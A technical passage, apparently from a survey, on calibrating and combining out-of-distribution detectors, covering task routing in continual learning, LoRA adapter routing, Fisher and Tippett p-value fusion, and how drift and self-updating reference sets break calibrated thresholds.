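| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 | 94.4% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.8% | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 63.3% | 65.2% | 92.0% |
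| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 54.6% | 58.0% | 94.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 45.7% | 51.7% | 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 47.1% | 47.6% | 72.4% |
| Average | | 65.5% | 67.9% | 87.6% |

On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, storing five examples per class raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.7%, nearly as much as storing 20, which raised it to 58.0%. Five are enough because each task has only two numbers to fit.

Calibration closed only about a tenth of the average gap between the system's accuracy and its accuracy when given each image's task. Most of the remaining errors come from detectors that don't separate the tasks well enough. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the calibrated system found the right task for 66.8% of images. When Kim and colleagues replaced its OOD method with the weaker ODIN, also calibrated on 20 examples per class, this fell to 43.0%, and the task detectors' average AUROC fell from 85.0% to 77.9%.

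### Comparing each task with its competitors

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) found in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that the same kind of scale-and-shift calibration had little effect in a later system, TPL. TPL's score already corrects for scale, which may explain this. TPL also uses information about the other tasks directly.

An input's distance from one task can be misleading without its distance from the others. Lin and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian distributions, both centred on 0. The standard deviation is 1 for task $t$ and 0.1 for the other tasks combined. The value 0 is the most typical for task $t$, but it is ten times as likely under the other tasks. The value 1 is less typical for task $t$ but almost impossible under the others. A router that uses only the distance from task $t$ would rank 0 as the better match for that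 task, although 1 is more likely to have come from it.

The best test for choosing between two known distributions uses the ratio of their densities. TPL approximates the logarithm of this ratio by combining the Mahalanobis distance $d_t(x)$ to the nearest class of task $t$ with the nearest-neighbour distance to stored examples from all other tasks:

$$S_t(x) = \frac{\beta_t}{d_t(x)} + d_{k\text{NN}}(x,\ \text{other tasks}).$$

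A high score here means that the input is close to task $t$ and far from the other tasks. To correct for scale, Lin and colleagues set $\beta_t$ so that the first term averages 1 on the training data of task $t$. The full system also uses the highest class output, divided by its average.

In five experiments with a pretrained image model, using the ratio raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 71.3%, and adding the class outputs raised it to 76.2%. Calibration in CLOM produced much smaller gains, although the two systems use different networks.

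The ratio is designed to choose among known tasks, not to reject unfamiliar inputs. For an input far from everything, the first term is close to zero, but the second is large for every task. All the tasks can then get high scores, so deciding when to fall back to the base model requires a separate test of absolute distance.

Lin and colleagues also compared 20 OOD detection methods as task routers. In each of the five experiments, methods with higher AUROC tended to give higher final accuracy, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. These routers compared uncalibrated scores. The correlations are consistent with the results from CLOM, where better separation mattered more than calibration.

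### When training on new tasks moves the old scores

Adding a separate adapter to a frozen base model doesn't change the existing adapters, so their scores stay the same. Scores can change when a system keeps training one shared network instead. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) tracked the OOD scores of such networks as they learned one group of classes after another.

Their score is the energy, computed from the classifier's outputs $h_c(x)$:

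$$E(x) = \log\sum_c \exp h_c(x).$$

The energy is close to the highest output when that output is much larger than the others. In this convention, a high energy indicates a familiar input, unlike a high distance.

In one experiment, a network learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, using iCaRL, a method that replays stored examples to prevent forgetting. The average energy of ID images from the first task fell from about 18 after that task to about 6 after the fifth, when OOD images scored between 6 and 8. The AUROC for the first task fell by 35 percentage points, although the network still classified its images well. A threshold of 12, set after the first task, would have flagged most of that task's images as OOD after the fifth.

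ElAraby and colleagues attribute the drop to training that raises the outputs for new classes relative to the old ones. Replay preserves the order of the old outputs, which is enough for classification, but it doesn't preserve their size.

Their correction, TOOD, first computes a separate energy for the classes of each task $t$, written $C_t$:

$$E_t(x) = \log\sum_{c\in C_t}\exp h_c(x).$$

It then shifts each energy so that its average $\mu_t$, measured on stored ID examples of task $t$, equals the average $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the most recent task. The final score is the highest of the shifted energies:

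$$S(x) = \max_t\,\big(E_t(x)+\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_t\big).$$

A second version uses the median and also matches the spread, measured by the median absolute deviation. Neither version requires knowing which task a test image belongs to.

This can change the ranking, which a single shift applied to all inputs cannot do. Suppose the old task's images now have an average energy of 6 and the new task's an average of 18, so TOOD adds 12 to the old task's energy.

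| Input | Old task's energy | New task's energy | Original score | Score after TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, from the old task | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 18 |
| OOD | 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 14 |

Before the correction, the OOD image looks more familiar than the ID image. Afterwards it looks less familiar, because the ID image has a much higher energy in the old task. But the shift also adds 12 to the OOD image's energy in the old task. If that energy had been 7 instead of 2, the OOD image would still have ranked above the ID image.

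The main experiments also add half the difference between the two highest shifted energies, because ID images usually stand out more clearly in one task. The next table gives the AUROC, averaged over all training stages, for the version that only shifts the averages. Its first column lists methods for training the network without forgetting.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
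|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 65.9% | 66.5% | | |
| BiC | 67.2% | 71.6% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| DER | 61.2% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| WA | 78.1% | 78.3% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| LwF | 72.2% | 73.2% | | |

ElAraby and colleagues report that TOOD recovered most of the 35 points that iCaRL lost on the first task. This case was unusually favourable, since iCaRL's average over all tasks and stages rose by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. In a separate test, adding the difference between the two highest energies accounted for 0.9 points with iCaRL, so the shift alone may have contributed nothing to its average. DER gained 8.1 points, about 2.4 of them from adding this difference.

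The correction can also make results worse. It lowered AUROC by 4.4 points on a sequence of 100 ImageNet tasks when used with WA, which already keeps the outputs of old and new classes on a similar scale.

Averaged over both CIFAR datasets and all five training methods, TOOD raised AUROC by 3.1 points. Dividing each task's energy by its standard deviation, without aligning the averages, lowered it by 3.6 points. A system that compares scores from several tasks therefore has to correct for differences in their averages as well as their spread.

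TOOD needs little data. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 200 stored images (40 per task), and results were stable from 50 to 100 images upwards.

### Why calibration cannot restore lost separation

Training on new tasks also changes distance scores, but in a way that calibration can't repair. ElAraby and colleagues measured the distance from each OOD image to its nearest ID image in feature space. Over the five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance fell about 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59. Because the features of old classes had moved little, the researchers concluded that new classes were filling the space between ID and OOD images, which they call manifold crowding.

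When they applied the same task-wise normalisation to distances from class prototypes, the average AUROC fell by 0.76 points.

An OOD image might lie 2.0 from the nearest class of task 1. Task 1's own images lie within 1.0 of their class, so the detector easily rejects the OOD image. Then the system learns task 2, and one of the new classes lies 0.8 from the OOD image. If task 2's own images also lie up to 1.0 from their class, the two tasks' scores are already on a common scale, and 0.8 is an ordinary distance for a task 2 image. A stricter threshold would reject the OOD image only by also rejecting every ID image more than 0.8 from its class.

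Calibration uses only the scores, so it cannot separate two inputs that have the same scores in every detector. If an ID image and an OOD image have the same distance from each class, for example, no rescaling can separate them. Calibration worked in the example above because the images had different energies, 6 and 3 for the ID image and 2 and 7 for the OOD image, which the original score combined in a misleading way.

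ElAraby and colleagues tested the two effects separately in a simulation with 16 classes placed on a sphere and OOD inputs at its centre. In the first version, the classes stayed well apart while the classifier learned two of them at a time. The energies of old and new tasks drifted about 18 units apart, and TOOD raised the AUROC by up to 5.1 points. In the second, the classes overlapped and the AUROC fell to about 50%. TOOD recovered essentially none of that loss.

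Further training can change the features, but it doesn't reliably help either. ElAraby and colleagues compared TOOD with ten epochs of extra training to separate ID from OOD energies. With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, the extra training gave an AUROC of 73.5%, against 66.5% for TOOD. On CIFAR-100 it gave 57.7%, slightly below the uncalibrated network's 58.1%. The extra-training results come from single runs.

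Crowding can also affect a library of separate adapters, even though their scores don't drift. Each new adapter covers another region of the feature space, so an unfamiliar input that was far from every earlier task may be close to the new one.

### Routing by norm, direction or fixed anchors

Some routers use the adapters' own weights instead of a separate detector. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, adapter $j$ adds the vector $B_jA_jx$ to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input and $A_j$ and $B_j$ are two small matrices. A router can compute the norm of this vector for each adapter and choose the adapter with the largest norm, on the assumption that an adapter produces its largest vectors for inputs from its own task.

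The norm has the same scale problem as a distance. Doubling $B_j$ doubles the adapter's response to every input, so the router can choose an adapter with larger weights regardless of the task. Suppose the average norm is 2 for adapter 1 on task 1 and 10 for adapter 2 on task 2. If an input from task 1 produces norms of 2 and 6, the router chooses adapter 2. Dividing each norm by the adapter's average on its own task gives 1 and 0.6, so the router chooses adapter 1.

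Dividing by the norm of the matrix $B_jA_j$ also removes the effect of larger weights and needs no ID examples. But it doesn't account for how strongly the adapter responds to inputs from its own task, which may not point in the directions that the matrix amplifies most. Neither correction guarantees that a strong response means a familiar input, because ordinary LoRA training uses only data from the adapter's own task and does nothing to keep the response to other inputs small.

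A router can avoid differences in magnitude by comparing directions. *LoRAWeaver*, the router for language models that stores a prototype for each adapter, takes this approach. With $r_j(x)$ for the adapter's response and $m_j$ for its prototype, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos_j(x) = \frac{r_j(x)\cdot m_j}{\lVert r_j(x)\rVert\,\lVert m_j\rVert}.$$

Doubling the adapter's weights leaves this number unchanged, so the router needs no calibration for magnitude.

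The same similarity can still mean different things in different adapters. The responses of a LoRA adapter lie in a space whose dimension is at most the adapter's rank, the inner size of its two matrices. If unfamiliar inputs produced responses in random directions, about 8.5% would have a similarity above 0.5 in an adapter of rank 8, but only about 1 in 90,000 would in an adapter of rank 64. Real responses don't point in random directions, and adapters in one library often have the same rank. But a threshold for rejecting unfamiliar inputs may need calibration even if the choice between adapters doesn't.

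Another design fixes a target point, or anchor, for every class before training and uses the same anchors for all adapters. Each adapter learns to place its inputs near the anchors for its classes, which removes the differences in distance that arise when each adapter learns its own class centres and scale. An adapter for a difficult task may still leave its ID inputs further from their anchors, and a shared threshold would then give it more false alarms. Adapters trained without the anchors would also need retraining, whereas z-scoring works on any detector that an engineer can run.

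### Wrong acceptances in a growing library

Even well-calibrated detectors let more unfamiliar inputs through as the library grows, because an input reaches an adapter if any one of the detectors accepts it. If each of $K$ detectors accepts an unfamiliar input with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one accepts it is

$$1-(1-\beta)^K.$$

With ten adapters and $\beta = 10\%$, this is 65%.

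| Accepted by each detector | 10 adapters | 50 adapters | 100 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

Choosing the lowest score first doesn't avoid this problem, because with one threshold on a common scale, the lowest score is below the threshold exactly when at least one score is.

Real detectors are not independent. Ten detectors that each accept 10% of unfamiliar inputs can together accept anywhere from 10%, if they all accept the same inputs, to 100%, if no two accept the same input. A single detector can also lower accuracy. Accuracy on EuroSAT fell when Yu and colleagues added the CIFAR-100 adapters, but hardly changed when they added any of the others. Engineers should therefore measure wrong acceptances with the whole library, and do so again whenever they add an adapter.

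Stricter thresholds can offset the growth, but they increase false alarms. Suppose each detector's scores are standardised and normal, and unfamiliar inputs score 2.93 standard deviations higher on average than ID inputs, with the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and accepts 10% of unfamiliar inputs. To keep the rate for the whole library at 10%, each detector has to accept far fewer:

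| Adapters | Unfamiliar inputs each detector may accept | Threshold | Own ID inputs each detector rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.645 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.05% | 0.62 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.21% | 0.07 | 47% |

Some rejected ID inputs would go to the base model and others to a different adapter that accepts them, so the share of inputs sent to the base model would understate the rate of routing errors.

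Lin and colleagues' comparison also shows how more competitors make routing harder. They divided the same 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into either 10 or 20 tasks. With smaller tasks, each detector was better at separating its own images from the rest, but the complete system was less accurate:

| Score used for routing | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks | Accuracy, 10 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
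| Mahalanobis distance | 86.9% | 91.2% | 69.0% | 65.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 85.9% | 90.2% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| Highest class output | 91.0% | 92.7% | 69.2% | 64.1% |

When the system was given the task, its accuracy rose from 95.7% with 10 tasks to 97.5% with 20, so classification within the tasks was not the cause.

An engineer can also calibrate the library as a whole by scoring held-out ID examples from every task with all the detectors, recording each example's lowest z-score, and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these lowest scores. About 5% of ID inputs will then go to the base model, if the mix of tasks in use matches the calibration set. Adding an adapter can lower an input's lowest score but never raise it, so the engineer has to reset the threshold each time. Resetting it brings the share of ID inputs sent to the base model back to about 5%, but it can't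 ensure that the others reach the right adapter or that the library still rejects as many unfamiliar inputs as before.

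## Combining several models that watch for the same inputs

Each adapter in a library has its own ID data. A system can also run several detectors on the same ID data, so that an input is either ID for all of them or OOD for all of them. This helps because one model often misses what another catches. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, compared three image encoders with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The score was the likelihood of an image's embedding under a density model. The AUROCs were:

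| Encoder | House numbers | Unseen classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 85.9% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |

Each of the three encoders performs best in one column, but an engineer can't know in advance which kind of image will arrive. Bhuyan's combination of all three reached at least 94% in every column.

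### Adding raw scores

Suppose detectors A and B now watch for the same inputs. A's ID scores still average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average 100 with a standard deviation of 30. An input scores 18 in A, which is eight standard deviations above average, and 95 in B, which is ordinary. Sums for ID inputs average 110 with a standard deviation of about 30, so this input's sum of 113 also looks ordinary and misses the anomaly that A detected. Averaging the two scores has the same problem, because the average is half the sum.

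Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones even when the larger scores are no more informative. Adding z-scores instead gives 7.8 for this input. For ID inputs, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.4 if A and B are independent. Converting each score to a p-value, the share of ID inputs that score at least as high, also removes differences in shape between the detectors' ID score distributions.

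### Letting any detector raise the alarm

A system can avoid adding scores by flagging an input whenever at least one detector does. Xue, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* that this rule raises the false-alarm rate. If $m$ independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the combined rate is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$, the same formula as for wrong acceptances in a library of adapters. Ten detectors at 5% each would flag about 40% of ID inputs. Keeping the combined rate at 5% would require setting each detector to about 0.5%, where it catches only extreme inputs.

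If the detectors' false alarms are not independent, the combined false-alarm rate can lie anywhere between $\alpha$ and $m\alpha$. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor with two separately calibrated branches, therefore measures the combined rate on held-out data.

A gate that accepts an input only if every detector accepts it follows the same rule. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, uses such a gate to check advice for people a model has turned down, for example for a loan. A search looks for changes to a person's data that would reverse the decision, and the gate discards changes that look unrealistic. The gate combines an isolation forest, a local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour detector, each with a 5% target. Ali notes that the guarantee covers each detector but not the three together. On real records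 from a census dataset, the detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the gate must reject between 7.1% and 17.9% of such records.

On a credit dataset, the gate cut the share of people for whom the search found an acceptable change from 92.4% to 31.8%. Requiring agreement added little to this drop, because the isolation forest alone cut the share to 33.8%. But the other two detectors made the suggestions more realistic. A detector not used in the search flagged 3.8% of the suggestions that passed the isolation forest and 0.8% of those that passed the full gate.

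Even when two alarms are required instead of one, the false-alarm rate still depends on how correlated the indicators are. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for monitoring processes, flags an observation when at least two of four indicators fire. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and all are independent, the combined rate is 1.4%. If they form two independent pairs, and the indicators in each pair always fire together, the combined rate is 9.75%. Two of *VSCOUT*'s indicators, a distance and a reconstruction error, are often correlated, so the method checks the overall rate on data from normal operation.

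### Fisher's method

Fisher's method, published in 1925, combines all the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_k$ for an input into one number:

$$X = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j.$$

For an ID input, each p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $-2\ln p_j$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the $k$ detectors are independent, these degrees of freedom add up, and the sum $X$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. A high $X$ means that the p-values, taken together, are unusually low for an ID input.

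With two detectors, the 5% threshold for $X$ is 9.49. The combined p-value also has a simple formula, $q(1-\ln q)$, where $q$ is the product of the two p-values. Tippett's method, published in 1931, uses only the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of detectors:

| p-value in A | p-value in B | $X$ | Combined, Fisher | Combined, Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 0.030 | 0.116 |
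| 0.02 | 0.90 | 8.0 | 0.090 | 0.040 |

At a 5% target, only Fisher's method flags the input that both detectors score as mildly unusual, and only Tippett's flags the input that detector A alone scores as very unusual. Bhuyan chose Tippett's because each encoder specialises in a different kind of OOD image.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) used Fisher's method to combine two statistics from a generative model. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 14 OOD scores from a single ResNet-50 classifier, using methods from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. Fisher's method averaged 89.8% AUROC over eight OOD datasets, compared with 88.5% for the smallest p-value and 88.4% for the best single score. Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores with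 CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and Fisher's method again beat the smallest p-value, by 96.7% to 95.5%.

### What correlation does to the false-alarm rate

Detectors that judge the same input are rarely independent, since a blurred photograph may look odd to all of them. In the extreme case, every detector gives the same p-value. If an engineer still uses the thresholds for independent detectors, with a 5% target, the false-alarm rates are:

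| Identical detectors | Fisher | Tippett |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 20.8% | 0.5% |

When ten detectors all respond to the same evidence, Fisher's method counts that evidence several times and raises too many alarms. Tippett's method corrects for ten chances of a false alarm when there was only one, so it raises too few alarms and misses OOD inputs.

Recalibrating the combined score fixes both errors. The engineer runs held-out ID inputs through the full combination and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. For two identical detectors, this raises Fisher's threshold from 9.49 to 11.98, which is the combined score when both p-values are 0.05. The engineer doesn't need to estimate the correlation between detectors, because the combined scores already reflect it.

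Reehorst and Schniter compute a conformal p-value from the combined score to get a finite-sample guarantee. The guarantee requires ID examples that were not used to design the combination or to convert the individual scores to p-values. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) also recalibrate on ID data after taking the larger of two rank-transformed statistics.

Bhuyan's system uses two versions of each encoder's embeddings, one standardised and one not. The two versions' scores have a rank correlation of about 0.92, while the correlation between encoders is only 0.17 to 0.39. To handle both levels of correlation, the system takes the smaller p-value within each encoder, converts it back to a p-value by its rank on in-distribution (ID) data, and then takes the smallest across the encoders. It also sets the final threshold on ID data, but it uses the same validation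 images for every step, so the exact conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

Bhuyan also proves that, at any p-value cut-off, the combination detects at least as many OOD inputs as the best encoder alone. But it also flags at least as many ID inputs. With three independent encoders, the cut-off must fall from 5% to 1.7% to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. An input with a p-value of 0.03 in one encoder and high values in the others would then pass, although that encoder alone would have flagged it.

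Dadalto and colleagues keep Fisher's statistic and adjust the chi-square distribution instead, using a correction published by Brown in 1975. It replaces the distribution with $c\,\chi^2_{k'}$, where

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[X]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[X]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

For two independent detectors, $X$ has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so $c=1$ and $k'=4$, and the correction has no effect. For two identical detectors, the variance is 16, which gives $c=2$, $k'=2$ and again a threshold of 11.98. For partly dependent detectors, the correction is approximate. It changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs.

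An engineer who wants a guarantee without recalibrating can use a rule that is valid however the p-values depend on each other. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses such rules, taken from work by Vovk and Wang, to combine p-values from several layers of a language model. Each rule multiplies a type of average of the p-values by a constant large enough for the worst case. One rule doubles the arithmetic mean, so p-values of 0.08 and 0.06 give 0.14, compared with 0.030 for Fisher's method under independence. Because the combined p-values can be this much larger, a detector that uses these rules may miss many out-of-distribution inputs.

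### ZODE and DSDE

Xue and colleagues' method, ZODE, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values that $m$ pretrained models give a single input, whereas the earlier use applied it to the p-values that one detector gives many inputs. ZODE flags the input if any p-value is at or below the limit for its rank, which is $\alpha r/m$ for the $r$-th lowest. With seven models and a 5% target, the limits are 0.7% for the lowest p-value, 1.4% for the second lowest, and so on up to 5%. If the two lowest p-values are 1.2% and 1.3%, ZODE flags the input because the second is below 1.4%. The Bonferroni correction, which holds every p-value to the 0.7% limit, would not. ZODE's false-alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$ if the detectors are independent, and at most $\alpha$ under some forms of positive correlation.

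Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSDE*, relax these limits when many models seem to recognise the input as OOD. Models that see nothing unusual give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of high p-values indicates how many such models there are. For a cut-off $\lambda$, the estimated share is

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

If two of seven p-values exceed $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimated share is 0.57. DSDE divides ZODE's limits by this estimate, which makes them 1.75 times as high. For an ID input the true share is 1, so an estimate that is too low raises the risk of a false alarm. DSDE sets $\lambda$ automatically from a bend in the sorted p-values.

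Geng and colleagues compared the rules on the same seven CIFAR-10 models, using nearest-neighbour distances. The table adds the false-alarm rate that each rule would have if the models were independent:

| Rule | False alarms, measured | False alarms, if independent | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model flags | 30.1% | 30.2% | 0.19% |
| At least half flag | 0.02% | 0.02% | 12.11% |
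| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.71% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli (valid under any dependence) | 1.9% | 1.9% | 12.54% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (ZODE) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.83% |
| DSDE | 5.1% | | 3.31% |

Both methods look like large improvements over the best single model, which accepted 11.06% of OOD inputs. But the results are suspiciously close to what we would expect if the models were independent. Five of the seven are ResNets of different depths, trained on the same images with the same loss, so they should often flag the same images.

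Some of the OOD results show the same pattern. If the seven models were independent, the share of images that all of them accept would be the product of their separate acceptance rates. For scene photographs, this product is 0.13%, close to the measured share of 0.10%. For house numbers, it is 0.0003%, but the measured share was 0.16%, hundreds of times higher. The models may look independent on some datasets because the experiments read those datasets in a different order for each model. The combined p-values would then come from different images, which would exaggerate the benefit of combining models. When Geng and colleagues enlarged the collection to 18 models, the share of OOD inputs accepted fell to 0.00% for scenes and textures, the two sets that fit this pattern, but rose slightly on one of the other three. Combining models still helped on those three sets, where ZODE with seven models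 accepted 3.0% of images, compared with 8.1% for the best single model.

On ImageNet, the models' false alarms were clearly correlated. With five models each set to flag 5% of ID images, the any-model rule flagged 11.5%, about half the 23% expected if the false alarms were independent. Xue and colleagues had to set ZODE's target to 6.5% to get an actual false-alarm rate of about 5%. ZODE then accepted 28.1% of OOD images, compared with 36.5% for the best of the five models. For four of the models, they chose the number of neighbours that let through the fewest OOD images, which an engineer without OOD data could not do.

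### Gains from calibration and from extra detectors

Calibration and extra detectors are usually introduced together, so a comparison has to hold one fixed to measure the effect of the other. In Geng and colleagues' results, replacing the best single model with seven models and a Bonferroni correction reduced the share of accepted OOD inputs by 5.4 percentage points. Replacing Bonferroni with DSDE on the same seven models reduced it by another 2.4 points. The possible ordering problem affects both figures.

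Dadalto and colleagues compared ways of combining the same 14 scores. The single scores had an average AUROC of 83.7%. Averaging the scores after rescaling each to a common range gave 89.1%, and averaging z-scores or p-values gave 89.3%. Fisher's method added another half point. Most of the gain over a typical single score therefore came from combining, and the choice of common scale hardly affected how well the combined score ranked inputs. More scores weren't always better. The best set of four reached 91.4% and included one of the weakest scores, but finding that set required OOD data.

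Reehorst and Schniter's results are less uniform. They started from CSI, a detector that computes three scores for each of four rotations of an image, divides them by typical values and adds them up. Their own rule converts each score to a p-value and then to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. It adds the squares of the clearly unusual values and gives the ordinary ones little weight. In a separate comparison, they kept this rule and increased the number of scores. The detection rates at 5% false alarms were:

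| Change | CIFAR-10 as ID data | SVHN as ID data |
|---|---|---|
| New rule, same 12 scores | 80.4% → 81.6% | 75.0% → 84.7% |
| Same rule, 4 → 24 scores | 82.6% → 86.2% | 98.0% → 97.8% |

The better rule helped most on SVHN, and the extra scores helped only on CIFAR-10. Reehorst and Schniter set the 5% threshold using the test images, so these figures measure only how well the combined score ranks inputs.

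*Don't Replace, Complement* combines existing detectors with a new signal that measures how unusual an image is within a small subspace of its predicted class. The method standardises this signal and an existing detector's score, then adds them with weights of 0.5 and 1. This raised AUROC on OOD images that resemble the ID classes for all 18 detectors on all seven image models, by an average of 5.5 points. As a control, adding a second existing detector in the same way, instead of the new signal, raised AUROC by an average of 3.4 points, about three fifths as much. Adding the new signal to pairs of existing detectors improved all 714 combinations, so it did contribute something of its own.

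Even when both scores are standardised, their sum needs its own threshold. If they are normally distributed and independent, and one has half the weight of the other, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1.12, so the usual cut-off of 1.645 gives 7% false alarms instead of 5%. If their correlation is 0.8, the same cut-off gives about 12.5%.

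## What breaks a calibrated threshold after deployment

A threshold set on held-out ID examples keeps its false-alarm rate only while new ID inputs resemble those examples. The inputs can change even if nobody retrains the model or adds a task. For example, when a hospital replaces a scanner, a camera lens gets dirty, or the days get shorter, inputs that the model still handles well can move further from the reference data.

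Suppose a detector's ID scores follow a normal distribution and then rise by one standard deviation. The 5% threshold used to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and now lies only 0.645 above it, so the false-alarm rate becomes about 26%. Stricter targets suffer more in relative terms:

| Target rate | After a rise of 0.5 SD | After a rise of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
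| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Z-scores and p-values offer no protection, because the stored means and calibration scores describe the old conditions.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured false-alarm rates for nearest-neighbour distance detectors in 96 combinations of encoder and dataset, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds were set on training examples to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but the average rate on in-distribution test data was 19.4%. The data came from the training and test sets of standard benchmarks, so part of the gap is probably due to calibrating on training examples rather than to a change in the world. The embeddings had spread out more than their mean had shifted, and correcting the mean alone closed none of the gap. Correcting both mean and variance closed about 75% of it when the correction was estimated from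 known in-distribution test data, but only 38% when it was estimated from the unlabelled stream.

### Weighting the calibration examples

Sometimes only the mix of ID inputs changes. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs doesn't. Here the output is the score, and the relation is fixed because a frozen detector always gives the same input the same score.

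If $f_{\text{old}}$ is the density of ID inputs at calibration and $f_{\text{new}}$ their density now, the density ratio is

$$w(x) = \frac{f_{\text{new}}(x)}{f_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

An input that has become five times as common has a ratio of 5. The weighted conformal p-value counts each calibration example by its ratio instead of counting it once:

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(x_i)\ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

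This is the ordinary conformal p-value when all weights equal 1. If the weights are the exact density ratios, it again keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target.

Suppose an engineer calibrates on 90 photographs taken in daylight and 10 taken at dusk, and the five highest scores all come from dusk. By winter, half of the ID photographs show dusk. The old 5% threshold flags nearly half of the dusk photographs, or almost a quarter of all ID inputs. Weighting each calibration photograph by its lighting condition's new share divided by its old share gives dusk a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and daylight a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. If a new dusk photograph scores lower than exactly four calibration photographs, its ordinary p-value is 5/101, just under 0.05, but its weighted p-value is 25/105, or 0.24, so the detector now accepts it.

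Weighting makes the calibration set less precise, because a few examples carry most of the weight. By the usual formula, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, these 100 photographs give about as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones. The weights also raise the smallest possible p-value. An input with a weight of 10 can't get a p-value below 10/110, or 9%, however extreme its score. Weighting can only change the proportions of conditions the engineer has already sampled, so it can't correct for a new sensor that produces inputs unlike any in the calibration set. For those inputs, $f_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the ratio is infinite.

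The engineer has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from recent ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability $g$ of being recent, the estimated ratio is $g/(1-g)$.

Recent inputs include OOD inputs, however, and the classifier can't distinguish new kinds of ID input from new kinds of OOD input. Suppose OOD inputs make up 5% of the stream and fall in a region that held 0.1% of the calibration distribution. Their estimated weight is then at least 50. With 100 calibration examples whose weights average 1, each of these OOD inputs gets a p-value of at least 50/150, so the detector misses them all.

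### When the detector updates its own reference set

Another way to follow a drift is to add live inputs to the reference set whenever the detector accepts them. If the detector wrongly accepts an OOD input, storing it lowers the distance scores of similar inputs. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector accepts anything within 0.5 of a reference example. It accepts an OOD input at a distance of 0.4 and stores it. A second OOD input lies 0.8 from the original data but only 0.4 from the stored input, so the detector accepts and stores that too. The accepted region keeps growing in this way.

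Balachandran calls this self-poisoning and studied it in two designs. One adds the most familiar-looking inputs to a bank of ID examples, as above. The other adds the most unusual-looking inputs to a dictionary of supposed OOD examples, then raises the score of anything similar. The table shows the average change in AUROC relative to the same detector without updates, for streams in which OOD inputs arrive in bursts and make up at most 10% of the total:

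| What the detector stores | Wrong entries | Change in AUROC | Repeat with new random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID bank | OOD inputs | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| OOD dictionary | ID inputs | −16.3 points | −11.4 points |

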